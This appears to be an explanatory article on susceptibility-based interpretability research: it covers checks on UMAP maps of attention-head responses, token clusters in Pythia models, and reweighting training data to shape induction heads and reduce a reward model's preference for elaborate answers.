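Wang and colleagues began their own checks with the UMAP settings. They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear throughout that range. Changing how tightly UMAP could pack neighbouring points made little difference. The fin at step 9,000 was still separate when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125.

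These checks make it unlikely that the shape is an accident of one setting, but every picture still came from UMAP. A plot of the first three PCA axes showed the long body and the separation of induction tokens, but no fin. The tokens that made up the fin in UMAP formed a dense clump inside the serpent's head.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the fin depends on the fourth and later axes, which together hold only 1.6 percent of the variance. Such a small share can still contain real structure, and random error would be unlikely to arrange tokens by how many spaces came before them. But UMAP makes the fin look like a major part of the serpent, when its tokens differ only slightly from the rest in the original susceptibilities.

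The best check does not use UMAP. Wang and colleagues took about 2 million tokens and, for each head, plotted the average susceptibility of the tokens with each pattern over training. The curves start close together and then spread apart, which confirms that the model comes to respond differently to different types of token.

The timing broadly agrees with the maps. The averages for spacing tokens begin to fall around step 1,000. The averages for induction patterns are small and negative until about step 2,000, then rise slowly, and start to rise quickly sometime before step 10,000.

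The averages are less helpful for the fin. When Wang and colleagues grouped spacing tokens by the minimum number of spacing tokens before them, from 1 to 80, the average response changed with that number. This supports the ordering along the fin but does not confirm that the fin split off, because an average cannot show whether there is a gap between two groups.

The sign of a head's value does not by itself identify an induction head. Wang and colleagues say that the induction heads express induction patterns while the rest of the model tends to suppress them. But Wang and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning* that once the circuit has formed, the raw averages for these patterns are positive for every head and differ only in size. The contrast between the induction heads and the others appears clearly only after rescaling each head's values.

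### Clusters in larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the work to Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched for clusters in the full susceptibility data and used UMAP only for illustration.

They first removed the response that the heads have in common, which would otherwise have dominated the distances between tokens. They then linked each of 780,000 tokens to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links, by weight, that lead out of the group. Conductance is about 1 for a random group and near 0 for a well-separated cluster.

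This gave 510 clusters in the 14-million-parameter model. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as the asterisk, which is in one set of clusters when it means multiplication and in another when it marks emphasis. Others group different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Most clusters are narrow, however. Their average token entropy is 1.23, equivalent to two or three equally common tokens per cluster.

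Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by splitting each susceptibility into two parts. One part depends only on the text and describes the patterns that make a token likely to follow its context. The other is the model's response to each pattern. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore be close together, unless the model responds to a difference between them. This may also explain why separately trained models have such similar maps, since they all learned from the same kind of text.

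They tested whether the model's loss landscape matters by replacing the sampled weights with random noise around the checkpoint. The noise still produced 288 clusters, but they were smaller on average and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. Sampling according to the loss evidently adds detail, but a good deal of structure appears without it. The first PCA axis held 87 percent of the variance with noise, compared with 71 percent for the usual method, so a long, thin map is not evidence of the landscape's finer structure.

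Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. About 51 percent of the 510 clusters had a matching feature in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, meaning a feature that was unusually active on at least 80 percent of the cluster's sampled tokens. Most matching features were active on less than 5 percent of tokens from other clusters.

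| Pythia model | Components measured | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the falling count suggests a problem with the method. Gordon and colleagues suspect that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow. The original 510 clusters still had a conductance well below 1 in every larger model, which means their tokens stayed closer together than chance would predict. Identical tokens might do so anyway.

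Spacing tokens also stand apart in the UMAP pictures of these models. But the pictures are of finished models, so they don't show whether a fin develops the same way during training. Repeating them at many checkpoints would take a lot of computation, because each run used 16 to 40 high-end graphics processors for up to five days.

### Changing the data to change the map

If the fin comes from long runs of spaces, removing them from the training data should remove it. Wang and Murfet retrained the 3-million-parameter model on text with each run of spaces replaced by a single space. When they mapped this model's responses to the original text, the fin's tokens had spread towards the tail and lost much of their order. The averages for spacing tokens, which do not depend on UMAP, also changed more than those for other patterns.

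They then tried to produce a new fin by replacing half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The new model's map had a second fin, ordered by the number of brackets before each token.

This is better evidence than another similar-looking map, because they predicted the result before training. But they mapped the new model on the altered text and do not show the original model's map of the same text. Long runs of brackets might form a fin in that map too, which would suggest that the fin comes more from the input than from anything the model had learned.

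Their induction experiment was more tightly controlled. They multiplied the training weight of tokens with strong induction scores on the second PCA axis by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With double or quadruple weight they formed earlier, and models at the highest setting often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The outcome is unsurprising, because a model that never has to predict repeated text gains little from learning induction, but it confirms that the axis picks out the text that drives the circuit's development.

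Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the same idea to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores, and this one tended to favour long or heavily formatted answers. They used susceptibilities to decide how much weight to give each training example.

Retraining raised accuracy from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on questions where the better answer had the plainer style. It lowered accuracy from 87.6 to 73.6 percent where the better answer had the more elaborate style, so the overall score barely changed. The same example weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. This extends susceptibilities to much larger models, but the team measured responses in test losses rather than individual attention heads, so the experiment did not produce a map like the serpent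 for those models.
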